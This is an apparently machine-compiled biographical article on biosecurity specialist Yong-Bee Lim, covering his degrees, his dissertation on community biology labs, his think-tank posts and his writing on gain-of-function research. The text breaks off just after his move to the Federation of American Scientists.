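# Yong-Bee Lim: career in biodefense and work on AI and biological risk

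## Who is Yong-Bee Lim, and how did he enter biodefense?

Yong-Bee Lim is an American biosecurity specialist who studies the security risks of new biological technologies and, more recently, how artificial intelligence changes those risks. He earned all his degrees at George Mason University in Virginia. While in graduate school, he held research posts at the US Department of Health and Human Services, the National Defense University and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He then became deputy director of two programs at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. From there he moved to the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization that now lists him as a former associate director.

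### The field and its vocabulary

Biodefense is the study and practice of preventing, detecting and responding to biological threats, especially deliberate ones such as an anthrax attack. The US government uses the term more broadly. A passage from the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy, reprinted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Class of 2018 Yearbook* (2018), lists natural outbreaks, accidents with dangerous pathogens and hostile use of biological agents as risks the country has to manage.

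Biosafety means measures that prevent accidental infection or release in work with biological agents, such as gloves, sealed cabinets and filtered air. Biosecurity means measures, such as locks and background checks, that stop people from stealing or misusing dangerous biological materials, equipment and knowledge, though some people now use the word for protection against nearly any biological harm. Spanish has a single word for both, *bioseguridad*. In the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *SB7.0 Biosecurity Fellowship* (2017), a collection of essays by people who attended a synthetic biology conference, Addy Linan Segura of Mexico's science ministry wrote that Mexicans use the word for good laboratory practice and for contamination of crops and people. Linan Segura thought that Mexico had no strategy for terrorism because the word was not used to cover it.

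Dual use describes knowledge or tools that can be used for both good and harm. A technique that makes a virus easier to grow may help a vaccine manufacturer and a weapons program equally. Experiments can't settle whether a government should fund such work or a journal should publish it. Those decisions involve law, money and institutions, which is the main reason a policy school teaches biodefense.

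George Mason's Schar School of Policy and Government offers a master's degree and a doctorate in biodefense. The program aims to prepare students for work where health, science and security meet, and to "bridge the gap between science and policy," according to *Gregory Koblentz*, the university's profile of the program's director. In her dissertation, Saskia Popescu, who had worked on infection prevention in a hospital, used political economy to explain why hospitals spend too little on it, as the program's newsletter, the Pandora Report, reported in *GMU Biodefense Graduate Student Awards* (2020). Another dissertation in the Schar School's index compared how the United States and South Korea use unapproved medical products in health emergencies.

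The school is also near the federal agencies that employ such people. Kathleen Danskin, a graduate quoted in the Pandora Report's *Program News*, chose George Mason because she could gain work experience while earning the degree, and because some of her fellow students would already have jobs in biosecurity. Lim took a similar approach, gaining work experience while he studied.

### From psychology to a doctorate

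Lim's first degree was in psychology. He stayed at George Mason University for a master's and then a doctorate in biodefense, with a specialization in terrorism and homeland security studies. The university's *Schar School Biodefense Students Selected for Distinguished Fellowship* (2025) lists his alumni years as 2013 for the master's and 2021 for the doctorate, but the dissertation index gives December 2020 for the doctorate. He may have completed the dissertation in 2020 and received the degree in 2021.

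He entered the doctoral program on a Presidential Scholarship (a Presidential Fellowship, according to the Pandora Report) and worked closely with Gregory Koblentz, who directed the program and later chaired his dissertation committee. According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory biography from Lim's time there, their work ranged from Syrian chemical weapons to the spread of CRISPR technology in academia.

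Those two subjects pose very different problems. In Syria, a government had a known kind of weapon and reasons to hide it. In the fall of 2013, after a United Nations investigation, the Assad government joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons and declared large stocks of sulfur mustard, sarin and VX, along with the chemicals needed to make them. The declared stockpile was gone by January 2016. But as NTI's *Syria Chemical Overview* explains, Western officials and the treaty's inspectors doubted that the declaration was complete, and chemical attacks continued. Finding weapons that a government hasn't declared is much harder than overseeing the destruction of those it has.

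With CRISPR, there is nothing comparable to declare or destroy. It is a gene-editing method in which a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. Researchers adopted it quickly because it was cheaper and easier than earlier methods, and they did so openly, for ordinary scientific reasons. Understanding what its spread means for security requires asking who can now do the work and how much training they still need. In his later research, Lim put those questions to people outside universities.

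In 2020 the program gave him its Frances Harbour Award, which recognizes community leadership, for recruiting new students and mentoring current ones. His dissertation, *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All* (2021), examines American community labs, which are shared biology laboratories open to local people and independent of universities, industry and government.

The Hertz Foundation, which funds doctoral students in science and engineering, has a web page titled *Yong-Bee Lim, PhD*, but it is an unfinished profile that still contains Latin filler text. The page repeats Lim's biography from the Federation of American Scientists and does not show that he was a Hertz Fellow, so this account leaves out that honor.

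### Early research posts

Lim's earliest dated post was a graduate student internship in 2012 and 2013 at the Department of Health and Human Services, in the part of the department that prepares for and responds to emergencies. He worked in the Division for At-Risk Individuals, Behavioral Health, and Community Resilience, and the job had little to do with germs. "At-risk individuals" are people who need extra help in a disaster, such as children or people with disabilities, and "behavioral health" covers mental health and addiction. According to the Livermore biography, he helped support the department's efforts during Hurricane Sandy, the Newtown school shooting and the Boston Marathon bombing.

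This was a sensible place to start for a psychology graduate partway through a biodefense degree, and it may be the best clue to how he connected the two subjects. An epidemic also leaves people frightened and bereaved, and it too does the most harm to those who depend on others for care. The same federal office would have to deal with them whether the outbreak was natural or deliberate.

Lim worked at two research centers of the National Defense University, a Department of Defense school for military officers and civilian officials. One was the Center for Technology and National Security Policy, and the other was the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction. His exact duties are less clear because the Johns Hopkins yearbook covers his work at the defense university, Livermore and the health department in a single sentence, with topics ranging from emerging technologies and weapons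 of mass destruction to emergency preparedness. Emergency preparedness fits the health department, and the other topics probably belong to the two defense posts.

The weapons center was interested in biology in those years, and in April 2016 it held a workshop for people from government, universities and nongovernmental organizations. *Security Implications of Emerging Biotechnologies* (DiEuliis and Lutes, 2016) summarizes the workshop and describes a concern that scientists were learning to engineer genomes faster than anyone could assess the results or deal with them responsibly. It is unknown whether Lim had any part in the workshop.

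By February 2017, Lim was a predoctoral research intern at the Center for Global Security Research, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laboratory is best known for designing nuclear weapons, and the center works on the policy side of such technologies. Lim studied how emerging technologies and "non-traditional actors" were affecting the benefits and risks of the life sciences. The yearbook describes his doctoral research in almost identical words, so the internship and his early dissertation work were probably almost the same project.

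### Synthetic biology in 2017

In February 2017 the American Society for Microbiology held Biothreats, a three-day conference in Washington on research, emergency response and policy. George Mason's program sent four students to cover it, and the Pandora Report's *ASM Biothreats 2017* (2017) lists their articles. Lim was not one of the four, but he also wrote about the conference in "The Biotechnological Wild West: The Good, the Bad, and the Underknown of Synthetic Biology."

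Lim reported on a panel on synthetic biology. The first speaker, Christopher Voigt of MIT, defined the field as the application of engineering principles to biological systems. According to the opening of Lim's report, which survives in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Biotechnological Wild West*, Voigt argued that growing computer power makes genetic sequences simpler to design and write, and that once the simple parts are easy, people can build more complicated systems out of them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already spent $110 million on synthetic biology in 2014 alone, according to *The Future of Destruction*, published by HDIAC, a defense information center.

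Then came "the bad." A second speaker, Hassell, set out three ways in which synthetic biology adds to biological risk, which the Pandora Report (2017) quotes from Lim's article:

- It makes existing microbes easier to enhance, for instance by helping them to survive longer in the environment or by making them cause more severe disease.
- It weakens controls on access. Governments restrict who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, but that does less good if someone can build the microbe from scratch.
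- It could produce new threats that someone has designed to get around existing countermeasures.

The second of these is the hardest for the older kind of biosecurity to handle, since that depends on guarding physical samples, and it also turned out to be the least hypothetical. In June 2017 Lim went to Singapore for SB7.0, the Seventh International Meeting on Synthetic Biology, as one of 33 biosecurity fellows chosen by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The fellows heard from David Evans, whose team had synthesized horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Anne Meyer, a bacteriologist and one of the fellows, later recalled that they had asked few questions, if any, about why the work was worth doing. Another fellow, András Sándor of Oxford, reported a proposal for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA and doubted that it would work well. A short list of forbidden sequences would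 catch only a handful of the worst toxins and viral parts, while a long one would flag most ordinary projects.

Lim's third heading, "the underknown," was the closest to his own research. Lack of knowledge and skill seemed to be less and less of a barrier to this kind of biology, and amateurs were taking it up. How much either development added to the danger was an open question in 2017, and it remained open after the conference.

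Lim's essay for the Singapore collection is more personal than the conference report. He called himself a "non-technical individual" used to seeing technology through "storm cloud gray" glasses, and he admitted that the scientists' enthusiasm was catching. He also noticed how little the scientists and biosecurity specialists listened to each other. Much of the audience walked out as the biosecurity panel began, and a scientist at the US embassy complained that security measures meant paperwork and having one's toys taken away. Lim was uneasy to learn that many of the researchers had no formal training in bioethics, and that those who mentioned risks in their talks never thought them serious enough to pause the work.

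Lim illustrated this with a packet of dried meat that US customs had confiscated on his way home because it was an animal product from Singapore. The agent took no interest in his explanation of how the manufacturer cooked and sealed it. Although he came from the security side, Lim wondered whether biosecurity rules felt the same to scientists. He ended by promising to work on closing the gap, partly by rethinking how the whole community governs research and partly through conversations between individuals. His account gives one visitor's impressions of a four-day conference, and the remedy is rather general.

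### The 2018 fellowship

The following year, the same Johns Hopkins center chose him for its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI), a competitive, part-time fellowship for people already working in or near the field. Fellows attend a series of events over a year, meet senior officials and one another, and then join an alumni network. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had also paid for the Singapore fellowship, funded ELBI.

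The class of 2018 had 28 members. In March they spent three days in Washington, where staff of the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy briefed them at the White House. They also visited the Department of Health and Human Services, where the presenters came from the emergency preparedness organization that Lim had interned for. A research symposium followed in July. In September the group went to Oxford for sessions on deliberate attacks, potential pandemic pathogens and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The Oxford visit ended with a tabletop exercise called Viral Storm.

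Most of the others came from laboratories, clinics or veterinary medicine. Lim was one of the few with a background in policy or emergency planning, roughly the position he had described in Singapore. At least one classmate shared his interest in community labs. Christopher Isaac, a biochemistry student from Alberta who had been doing synthetic biology since he was 16, was planning biosecurity research that would include them. Lim was by then a doctoral candidate, and he began visiting such labs himself the next year.

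## What did his doctoral research find about amateur biology labs?

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is biology that people do outside universities, companies and government. Some are amateurs, and others are professionals working in their own time. *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) traces the idea to about 2000, when scientists finished a working draft of the human genome and journalists predicted that amateurs would explore DNA as amateur astronomers explore the sky. In 2005 Rob Carlson, a researcher who had worked with the first synthetic biologists, described in *Wired* the lab he had built in his garage from equipment he bought online. Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell later started a message board, DIYbio.org, and used it to announce evenings in local bars where small groups did simple experiments, such as extracting DNA from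 strawberries. The first official American meet-up took place in May 2008, according to *The Global “DIYbio” Community* (Kuiken, 2020).

The recession helped the movement grow. Skilled people were out of work, and shrinking biotech companies were selling used equipment on eBay at prices hobbyists could afford. People who had been experimenting in kitchens and garages pooled their money and moved into commercial space. The first American community labs, the kind Lim studied, opened in December 2010. They rely on volunteers, donations, paid classes and membership fees, which were about $85 to $100 a month in 2013.

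### Why security specialists worried

In 2008, the year of that first meet-up, a congressional commission predicted a bioterrorist attack by 2013. Grushkin and colleagues recount that the press soon linked this fear to the hobbyists. The *Wall Street Journal* asked in 2009 whether biohackers were a threat to national security. *The New York Times* later suggested that amateurs might use data from a controversial bird flu study to start an epidemic, and *The Atlantic* imagined anonymous hobbyists designing a virus to kill the president.

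The headlines reflected a serious argument. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer, a geneticist at Stony Brook University, had recreated poliovirus using genetic material he ordered online. George Church, the Harvard bioengineer Bobe worked for, proposed licensing DIY synthetic biologists. In 2010 the White House recommended "prudent vigilance" and no new regulation.

But Wimmer was a professional with a university lab, and so were the scientists behind the horsepox synthesis that Lim heard about in Singapore. Their work implies a danger from hobbyists only if hobbyists could do something similar and some would want to.

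### Three assumptions and nine labs

In *For Liberty and Accessible Science for All*, which he wrote under Gregory Koblentz, Lim breaks the fear down into three assumptions that he attributes to biorisk specialists:

- The DIYbio community is likely to harbor people who mean harm, because its ideology is disruptive.
- Its members can carry out complex scientific projects now that they have the tools and protocols.
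- It heralds a world in which anyone, anywhere can obtain the equipment and information for biology.

The alarm depends on all three claims. Cheap equipment poses little weapons risk if the people who have it can't use it, or only want to do harmless experiments such as making yeast glow. Lim argues that earlier research offers little or no evidence for any of the claims, mainly because nobody had thoroughly described the community since it emerged.

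Between 2019 and 2020, Lim studied nine community labs across the United States. He visited seven as an "active observer," but the COVID-19 pandemic kept him from visiting the other two. He also interviewed 43 members and leaders over Skype. The Schar School's *Biodefense Dissertations by Graduation Date* lists his dissertation under December 2020, while the university's repository gives 2021. The Schar School list also includes a dissertation from a year earlier by Katherine Paris, who started from a technology and studied the risk that people will misuse genome editing. Lim focused first on the people using the technology.

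Nine labs may be a large or modest share of the total, depending on the definition used. In *Short on time and big on ideas*, de Lange, Dunn and Peek (2022) gathered data on eleven community labs and estimated that these were half of all the organizations worldwide that fit their definition. The movement's own directory uses a looser definition and lists 64.

Lim's abstract describes the topics of his findings but not his conclusions. He covers why founders start these labs, why members join and stay, how the labs are organized, led and funded, and how far they democratize the life sciences. He then combines these findings with research on bioterrorism, information technology and the social study of science in a threat assessment that tests the three assumptions.

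Lim's research appears to have questioned whether amateur biology, or DIYbio, should be classified as an emerging threat. He presented the work at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2020, in a Biohacking Village talk titled *You Know what They Say When You Assume*. He promised to lay out the framework that national security experts seem to use, show how it might classify DIYbio as an emerging threat, and then describe the "nuances that complicate this allegedly straightforward assessment." Other researchers have since cited the dissertation to support the view that most DIY biologists value safety and try to work safely.

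His recommendations aim to correct mismatches between the security account of the labs and the labs themselves, to get biorisk specialists and DIY biologists talking to each other, and to improve threat assessments. The second aim is close to what he had promised to work on after Singapore.

### Do the members mean harm?

The movement does have a rebellious streak. In *Envisioning grassroots science* (2025), a study of Canada, Britain and Germany, one survey participant preferred DIY biology to academia to avoid being "boxed into an extremely limited role due to the lack of a PhD." That is a complaint about career limits, which is very different from wanting to hurt anyone. Interviews are a good way to find this kind of difference, which a security analyst reading manifestos could easily miss.

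An earlier survey by Grushkin and colleagues had similar results. It received 359 replies to an online questionnaire in early 2013, mostly from the United States. About 41 percent of respondents called their projects educational, the most common category, and 73 percent leaned toward openness about their work. Three quarters opposed more government oversight at the time, but 43 percent thought there should be some in the future.

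None of this evidence could expose someone planning an attack, who would be unlikely to confess over Skype or on a questionnaire. The sample is also too small. Even if Lim's 43 interviewees had been chosen at random, had all answered honestly, and had meant no harm, a common rule of thumb (divide three by the sample size) would rule out only a rate of ill intent above about 7 percent, and security services worry about far rarer threats. Lim's method can test the assumption as he states it, that the community's ideology makes malice likely, but it can't show that every member is harmless.

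### Skill and access

Observation should be a better way to assess skill, because it's hard to fake competence at a lab bench for long. Much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and written instructions don't fully convey. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, argue that outsiders overstate how sophisticated community lab work is, since amateurs struggle even with rudimentary experiments and the members doing more advanced work tend to be trained biologists.

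The 2013 survey supports them, at least for its time. In the previous two years, 45 percent of respondents had added a gene to bacteria or yeast, but only 13 percent had synthesized a gene. Nearly all worked at biosafety level 1, the level for open-bench work with organisms that don't cause disease. Twelve of 210 had done work that called for the next level up, mostly with human cell lines.

de Lange and colleagues complicate this picture. In interviews with sixteen lab managers and members, they found technically challenging projects, high-end equipment and professional expertise. That is some support for the assumption about capability. Still, a project can be very hard without being dangerous, and being able to do one difficult thing with a professional at your elbow is not the same as being able to make a pathogen alone. The interviewees also had trouble cooperating, partly because living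 organisms need attention at particular times.

The idea that "anyone, anywhere" can do amateur biology looks like an exaggeration. Eireiner (2025), in *Make your own laboratory*, cites a 2021 community survey in which 76 percent of respondents held or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Her own interviewees in Canada, Britain and Germany were short of money and relied on universities for supplies. This is disappointing for a movement that wants to open science to everybody. It might reassure a security specialist, but trained biologists are also the people best able to do harm.

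According to *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023), suppliers in an industry consortium added another barrier by agreeing to ship only to valid business addresses, but experimenters report that the companies don't verify the addresses.

### The people a lab visit misses

Lim studied community labs, which are only one part of DIYbio. People who work alone at home have no lab manager to introduce a visiting researcher. In the 2013 survey, 26 percent of respondents worked at home at least some of the time, but only 8 percent worked nowhere else, so most home experimenters also worked around other people elsewhere. The 8 percent figure is probably too low, because people who work alone are less likely to hear about a community survey or answer it. Eireiner acknowledges the same weakness in her 23 interviews, because she recruited people through events, labs and referrals.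 She also found that Canadians talked casually about their home labs, while some people in Germany and Britain avoided the subject, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that they had none.

Lim does not explain in his abstract how he chose the nine labs or whether any others refused a visit. Any refusals would also tilt the sample toward good behavior, because a badly run lab would have more reason to refuse than a well-run one.

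The findings may also be out of date. Lim calls the study a snapshot of 2019 and 2020, and the pandemic was hard on labs that depend on people meeting in person. British groups lost members after it began, and a Montréal lab closed its physical space indefinitely in 2022. American labs may have fared differently, but a policymaker would want to check that his description of how they run is still accurate before relying on it.

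### Can the labs police themselves?

In her 2021 article *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories*, Sundaram urges policymakers to treat these labs as legitimate parts of science and to pay attention to community norms. She thinks the debate about regulation tends to ignore how much oversight already exists. The summary published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk raises the questions of whether something unregulated must be unsafe and whether regulation necessarily makes practice safer.

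Some of the existing oversight is specific. At Genspace in Brooklyn, directors evaluated each new member and project, and consulted outside biosafety officers and professors when they lacked the expertise to assess a project. BioCurious in Silicon Valley required safety training even for experienced biologists, and a committee could reject work with organisms that were not on an approved list. Lab leaders met the FBI at conferences in 2011 and 2012, and afterward had agents they could call. Other measures were less specific. The entire safety entry in the American draft code of ethics of 2011 is "Adopt safe practices." Grushkin, whose report supplies much of this evidence, co-founded Genspace.

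The pandemic was a harder test of self-regulation. In March 2020 Just One Giant Lab, an online platform where volunteers worked on COVID-19 projects, set up a biosafety board that published fifteen pages of guidelines within weeks. Most board members wanted only to advise. Some doubted that volunteers would accept orders, and some worried about liability. Later that year a group that had published instructions for a self-administered vaccine asked about joining. The group stopped taking part after an informal call, though people involved have different memories of whether the platform turned it away. Community norms seem to have kept the project off the platform, but they could not stop it, and the group still had its own website.

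By 2026, people worried about community labs had a stronger case than in 2013. They argue that a lack of tacit knowledge is a temporary barrier, because these labs let novices learn from trained scientists, and AI can now supply some of the missing advice. They also point out that screening of DNA orders remains largely voluntary. A federal policy to tie research funding to screening was due to take effect in April 2025, but an executive order paused it the next month. In 2026 the authorities discovered an illegal lab in a Las Vegas home, which shows that someone can set up a lab in secret but is poor evidence about community labs that advertise their classes and let neighbors in.

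The most useful disagreement between the two sides is about how a community lab affects someone who might become dangerous. The lab teaches that person skills, but it also puts them among people who may notice something wrong. Strict rules for the labs could reduce the teaching but lead people to work at home, where nobody is watching. Which effect is larger depends on what members do after they leave, and finding out would mean following them for years.

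## What did he do at the Council on Strategic Risks?

The Council on Strategic Risks (CSR) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan institute that studies major security threats and how they make one another worse. Its mission statement, reproduced on the Longterm Wiki, lists three parts. The Center for Climate and Security covers climate change, and the Janne E. Nolan Center on Strategic Weapons covers weapons, including nuclear and biological ones. The Converging Risks Lab brings together experts from the rest of CSR and elsewhere in security to work on problems that cross their fields, according to *Program areas at The Council on Strategic Risks*, a page in Cause IQ's nonprofit directory.

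Converging risks are security risks that interact and worsen one another. In July 2021 the lab and the Woodwell Climate Research Center published "Converging Crises in North Korea." The Center for Climate and Security lists Catherine Dill, Alexandra Naegele and Natalie Baillargeon among its authors. According to a *Project summary*, "Converging Crises in North Korea" projects how climate change will affect the country's crop yields, inland flooding and sea level. North Korea has nuclear weapons and a history of famine, so a run of bad harvests could matter to analysts who normally track its missiles.

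The idea's weakness is that nearly every risk interacts with another. A climate model can estimate a rice harvest, but it is much harder to predict how a hungry country's government will behave, and the security conclusions depend on that prediction.

### The 2020 webinar

Lim wrote about CSR before he joined it. On May 28, 2020, CSR held a webinar on what future attackers and defenders might learn from COVID-19. Lim was a doctoral candidate at the time and not one of the speakers, but he reported on the webinar for his program's newsletter in *The Future Bioweapons Threat* (Lim, 2020).

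The panelists had unusually varied backgrounds. Andy Weber of CSR had been the assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. Max Brooks wrote the zombie novel *World War Z*. Alexander Titus worked on biotechnology and data science, and Saskia Popescu, from Lim's program, was working for a hospital company. Christine Parthemore, CSR's chief executive, and Natasha Bajema, a CSR senior fellow, moderated.

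Weber argued that the spread of COVID-19 through naval ships made biological weapons more tempting to anyone who wanted to keep American forces from fighting. He also thought that deterrence was weaker because such weapons were cheap and easy to develop. Brooks added that American superiority in conventional war pushes enemies toward indirect methods, such as shutting down a port with a biological weapon.

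Lim reported the point about ease without comment, though he was then finishing a dissertation that questioned a similar assumption about amateurs. The two views are compatible because the difficulty of the work depends on who does it, and a government can hire trained staff, while a hobbyist usually can't.

Popescu was more concerned with hospitals. She said it is hard to persuade their administrators to invest in preparedness because it adds a permanent cost. All the panelists agreed that government funding surges after a crisis, as it did after the anthrax letters of 2001 and the Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, and then dries up. They wanted steady funding and administrations that would treat biological threats as a priority between emergencies.

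Lim ended with the panel's shared hope that biological threats could become "a relic of history." CSR already had a project with a similar aim. *Making Bioweapons Obsolete* (Singh, Parthemore and Weber, 2019) summarized a workshop for CSR and Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

### His posts

Lim joined CSR after his doctorate, though the exact month is unclear. Bickell (2025), in *GMU Biodefense Alumni at Work*, says he worked there from the time he earned the degree. By May 2022 he was representing CSR in a webinar organized by CSPO, a science policy group at Arizona State University. CSPO's announcement, *What Is Biosecurity for the Twenty-First Century?* (2022), describes the US response to the 2001 attacks as "guns, gates, and guards" and predicts that this model will fail once do-it-yourselfers, a group Lim had studied for two years, can edit genes.

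He started at the Nolan Center, where he was a fellow and deputy director. In April 2023 CSR announced that he had moved to the Converging Risks Lab, also as deputy director, to work on "cross-cutting security issues" (Center for Climate and Security, *CSR Announces New Staff, Internal Moves*, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists, which he joined in March 2025, describes him as a former deputy director of both programs, posts he held one after the other.

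The Milken Institute, a think tank, invited Lim to speak on a panel called "A Roadmap for Biosecurity." A biography he supplied to the institute gives him a second title, biosecurity projects manager for CSR, so he still worked on biology after moving to the lab. It also says that he "wrote extensively on biological risks and solutions" at the Nolan Center, but does not name any of that writing.

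CSR continued its biosecurity work after he left. In October 2025, the catastrophic biological risk newsletter GCBR Organization Updates reported that CSR and a German military institute had hosted a group of mid-career fellows and a meeting in Berlin on early warning.

### Colleagues

Bajema is the CSR colleague with the clearest link to Lim's own research. In 2018, before Lim worked at CSR, he and Bajema wrote "The Digitization of Biology" with Diane DiEuliis and C. Lutes, who had summarized the National Defense University's 2016 workshop on biotechnology. The paper discusses new risks and what they mean for governance. The university's weapons center published it, and it is the most definite product of Lim's connection with the center.

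There is less evidence that Lim worked closely with Weber and Parthemore. He reported their remarks in 2020 and later worked at the institute Parthemore ran, so they probably had some contact, but this doesn't show that they wrote or ran anything together.

Lim succeeded Andrea Rezzonico as deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab when she became head of ecological security at the Center for Climate and Security. Rezzonico had earlier announced a report on how deforestation and climate change contribute to instability. According to the Center for Climate and Security, experts from all three parts of CSR wrote it. Lim may have been one of them, since the Nolan Center took part, but the announcement doesn't name him.

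In these years Lim worked most visibly with Popescu, who is not described here as a CSR employee. They wrote an article together in 2023 and attended the same workshop in 2024.

### The argument over gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it raises little concern, such as work on crops that tolerate drought or microbes that digest plastic. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous by helping it spread or cause worse disease.

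The debate over gain-of-function research became a public fight over bird flu. In early 2012, federal officials asked Michael Imperiale, a virologist, to read drafts of two papers on altering a lethal strain so that it might spread among people. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), a foreign government considered one draft too risky to mail or email. The officials who had funded the work thought it was vital for preparing for a flu pandemic, but some scientists feared it could cause one.

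The US government has changed the rules several times since. It stopped funding new experiments of this kind in 2014 and introduced a review framework in 2017, and in 2023 a federal advisory board recommended further changes, as Parker (2023) set out in testimony to a House committee. Gregory Koblentz, who had supervised Lim's dissertation, also wanted reform. In a *New York Times* essay that the Pandora Report (2023) quotes, he and Rocco Casagrande called the American approach to lab accidents and misuse "reactive and haphazard."

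In November 2023 the House of Representatives voted to bar the Department of Health and Human Services from funding work that enhances potential pandemic pathogens. Lim and Popescu replied the next month with "Parsing the Great Gain of Function Debate," published in an issue of the American Foreign Policy Council's journal, *Defense Dossier* (DiEuliis, Lim and colleagues, 2023). Lim was working at CSR at the time but signed the article as a visiting scholar at Arizona State University, so it is not a CSR publication.

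Lim and Popescu think supporters and skeptics of the research are talking past each other. Supporters say it builds basic knowledge, shows how pathogens may be changing and speeds up treatments. Skeptics answer that the knowledge isn't worth the risk, that there are other ways to prevent disease, and that the experiments have never directly produced the promised benefits.

The article opposes a ban, mainly because it would scare scientists away from much more than the forbidden experiments. It predicts that within three to five years, researchers would be avoiding gain-of-function work in general out of caution, including work on manufacturing and cleaning up pollution. The country would be slower to develop tests and vaccines, and less prepared for drug-resistant infections. AI models trained on biological data would lack data from the experiments that weren't done, and competitors without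 such a ban could pull ahead.

Much of this argument depends on the chilling effect, because the House measure did not apply to plastic-eating microbes. The effect is plausible, since a scientist who isn't sure what the measure covers may drop a project rather than risk losing a grant. But Lim and Popescu don't estimate how often that happens or look at the obvious precedent, the 2014 funding pause. Evidence that the pause drove researchers out of neighboring fields would have strongly supported their case.

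The AI argument has less support. They claim that models without this data would be worse at predicting how viruses evolve, and their source is a British defense ministry report on machine learning with limited data. Missing data can hurt a model, but the article doesn't address whether these few experiments would add much to what scientists already learn from natural strains.

### Three recommendations

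Lim and Popescu do want stricter rules in one respect. Federal oversight of gain-of-function work applied only to government-funded projects, and they would extend it to all life science ventures, however they are funded. This is probably their best proposal, because private funding for biology is growing and a dangerous virus is just as dangerous when a company pays for the work. The proposal also counters the suspicion that they are simply defending scientists from regulation.

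Next they recommend "just culture," an approach from health care in which staff can report mistakes and near misses without automatic punishment, though negligence still has consequences. The idea is that a lab can fix a faulty procedure only if somebody admits that it nearly caused an accident, and people won't admit this if they expect to lose their jobs.

Finally, they want to test new ways of governing research before imposing them. They borrow "violet teaming" from Titus, the panelist from the 2020 webinar, who had proposed it with Adam Russell for AI systems. One group looks for weaknesses in a system while its designers build in safeguards, and both repeat this as the system develops. Lim and Popescu want pathogen researchers and security specialists to do the same. Lim had called for something similar after Singapore, when he wanted scientists and security people to talk to each other,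 but this proposal includes a procedure.

Just culture helps with accidents, but it doesn't address Representative Thomas Massie's complaint, quoted in the article, that the research could "create a cookbook" for the next pandemic. A lab that reports every near miss could still publish dangerous instructions. Violet teaming might prevent that, but only if the security specialists can stop an experiment, and Lim and Popescu don't say that the specialists would have that power. One benefit they list is better planning to reduce risks "once the research is complete," but that is late if the result itself is dangerous.

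### The strongest objection

The hardest objection for Lim and Popescu to answer is the skeptics' claim that the risky experiments have never directly delivered what their supporters promised. If that is true, the experiments don't justify even a small chance of a pandemic, which would endanger billions of people who have no say in the research and don't share in America's lead in biotechnology.

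Lim and Popescu report the claim but don't rebut it. They credit gain-of-function research with contributing to disease surveillance and to live vaccines, which use a weakened form of a germ, but they don't name a vaccine or treatment that needed the dangerous kind of experiment. Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues also vouch for the field in general terms. In *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (2023), they describe adding and removing a pathogen's functions as valuable ways to understand it and develop vaccines. That supports gain-of-function research as a method, which few people want to abolish. Doubts about what it has delivered continued in 2024, when the magazine Undark published *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*.

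Some critics think this research has already caused harm. In Senate testimony, Ebright (2024), a Rutgers microbiologist who co-founded the group Biosafety Now, argued that lapses in US oversight of the research likely contributed to the origin of COVID-19. That claim is disputed, and the origin of the outbreak remains uncertain. The objection doesn't depend on it, because a possible accident with an enhanced virus is a concern however COVID-19 began.

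Lim and Popescu's best reply is that an American ban would not bind other countries, and that researchers and companies might move to places with weaker rules. For a virus that crosses borders, this could cancel much of the gain in safety. But that doesn't mean the United States should fund every such experiment, because it could refuse the riskiest ones and closely review the rest. Lim and Popescu never say in the article where that line should go, and a supporter of the research could agree with nearly all of their argument and still want some experiments banned.

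### The Bulletin, NATO and Wilton Park

Lim was also an editorial fellow at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2021, and he still listed the fellowship in his Milken biography after he moved to the lab. He wrote at least one article for the magazine, which files it under biosecurity and disruptive technologies.

In April 2023, the month CSR announced his new post, the United States and NATO held a four-day conference in Washington on weapons of mass destruction and arms control. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Stands at a Crossroads for International Arms Control* (2023) reports that more than 50 allies and partners sent representatives, and quotes NATO's secretary general accusing Russia of ignoring or abandoning much of the network of arms control agreements. NATO's announcement doesn't mention Lim, and it is unclear what part he played.

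His role at Wilton Park, an agency of the British foreign ministry that hosts private policy discussions, is better documented. In August 2024 it brought together just over 40 British and American experts to discuss antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria and other microbes evolve so that drugs no longer work on them. Lim led a discussion session and helped review the final report, according to Bickell, a student in his old program. Popescu also reviewed the report and contributed a briefing on public health.

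Wilton Park's *Through the Kaleidoscope* argues that governments have treated drug resistance too narrowly, as a health problem. Resistance can also weaken an army, since wounded soldiers need antibiotics that work, and war makes resistance worse. The report also warns that somebody could exploit resistance deliberately. These are converging risks in CSR's sense, and the link between war and untreatable infection is easier to trace than the link between harvests and nuclear arsenals.

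Calling resistance a security threat may bring in defense money and attention, which is an open aim of the report. It could also shift effort toward soldiers and deliberate misuse and away from clean water and ordinary clinics, although the report lists poor sanitation as a cause of resistance in vulnerable regions. Lim later told Bickell that much work remained, but that there were practical solutions and dedicated people pursuing them.

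## What has he said about AI and biology, and where does he work now?

On March 7, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) announced that Lim was joining its Global Risk team as associate director, after his two posts at CSR. Scientists founded FAS in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb. The Global Risk team works on threats that could cripple or destroy humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics or an asteroid collision.

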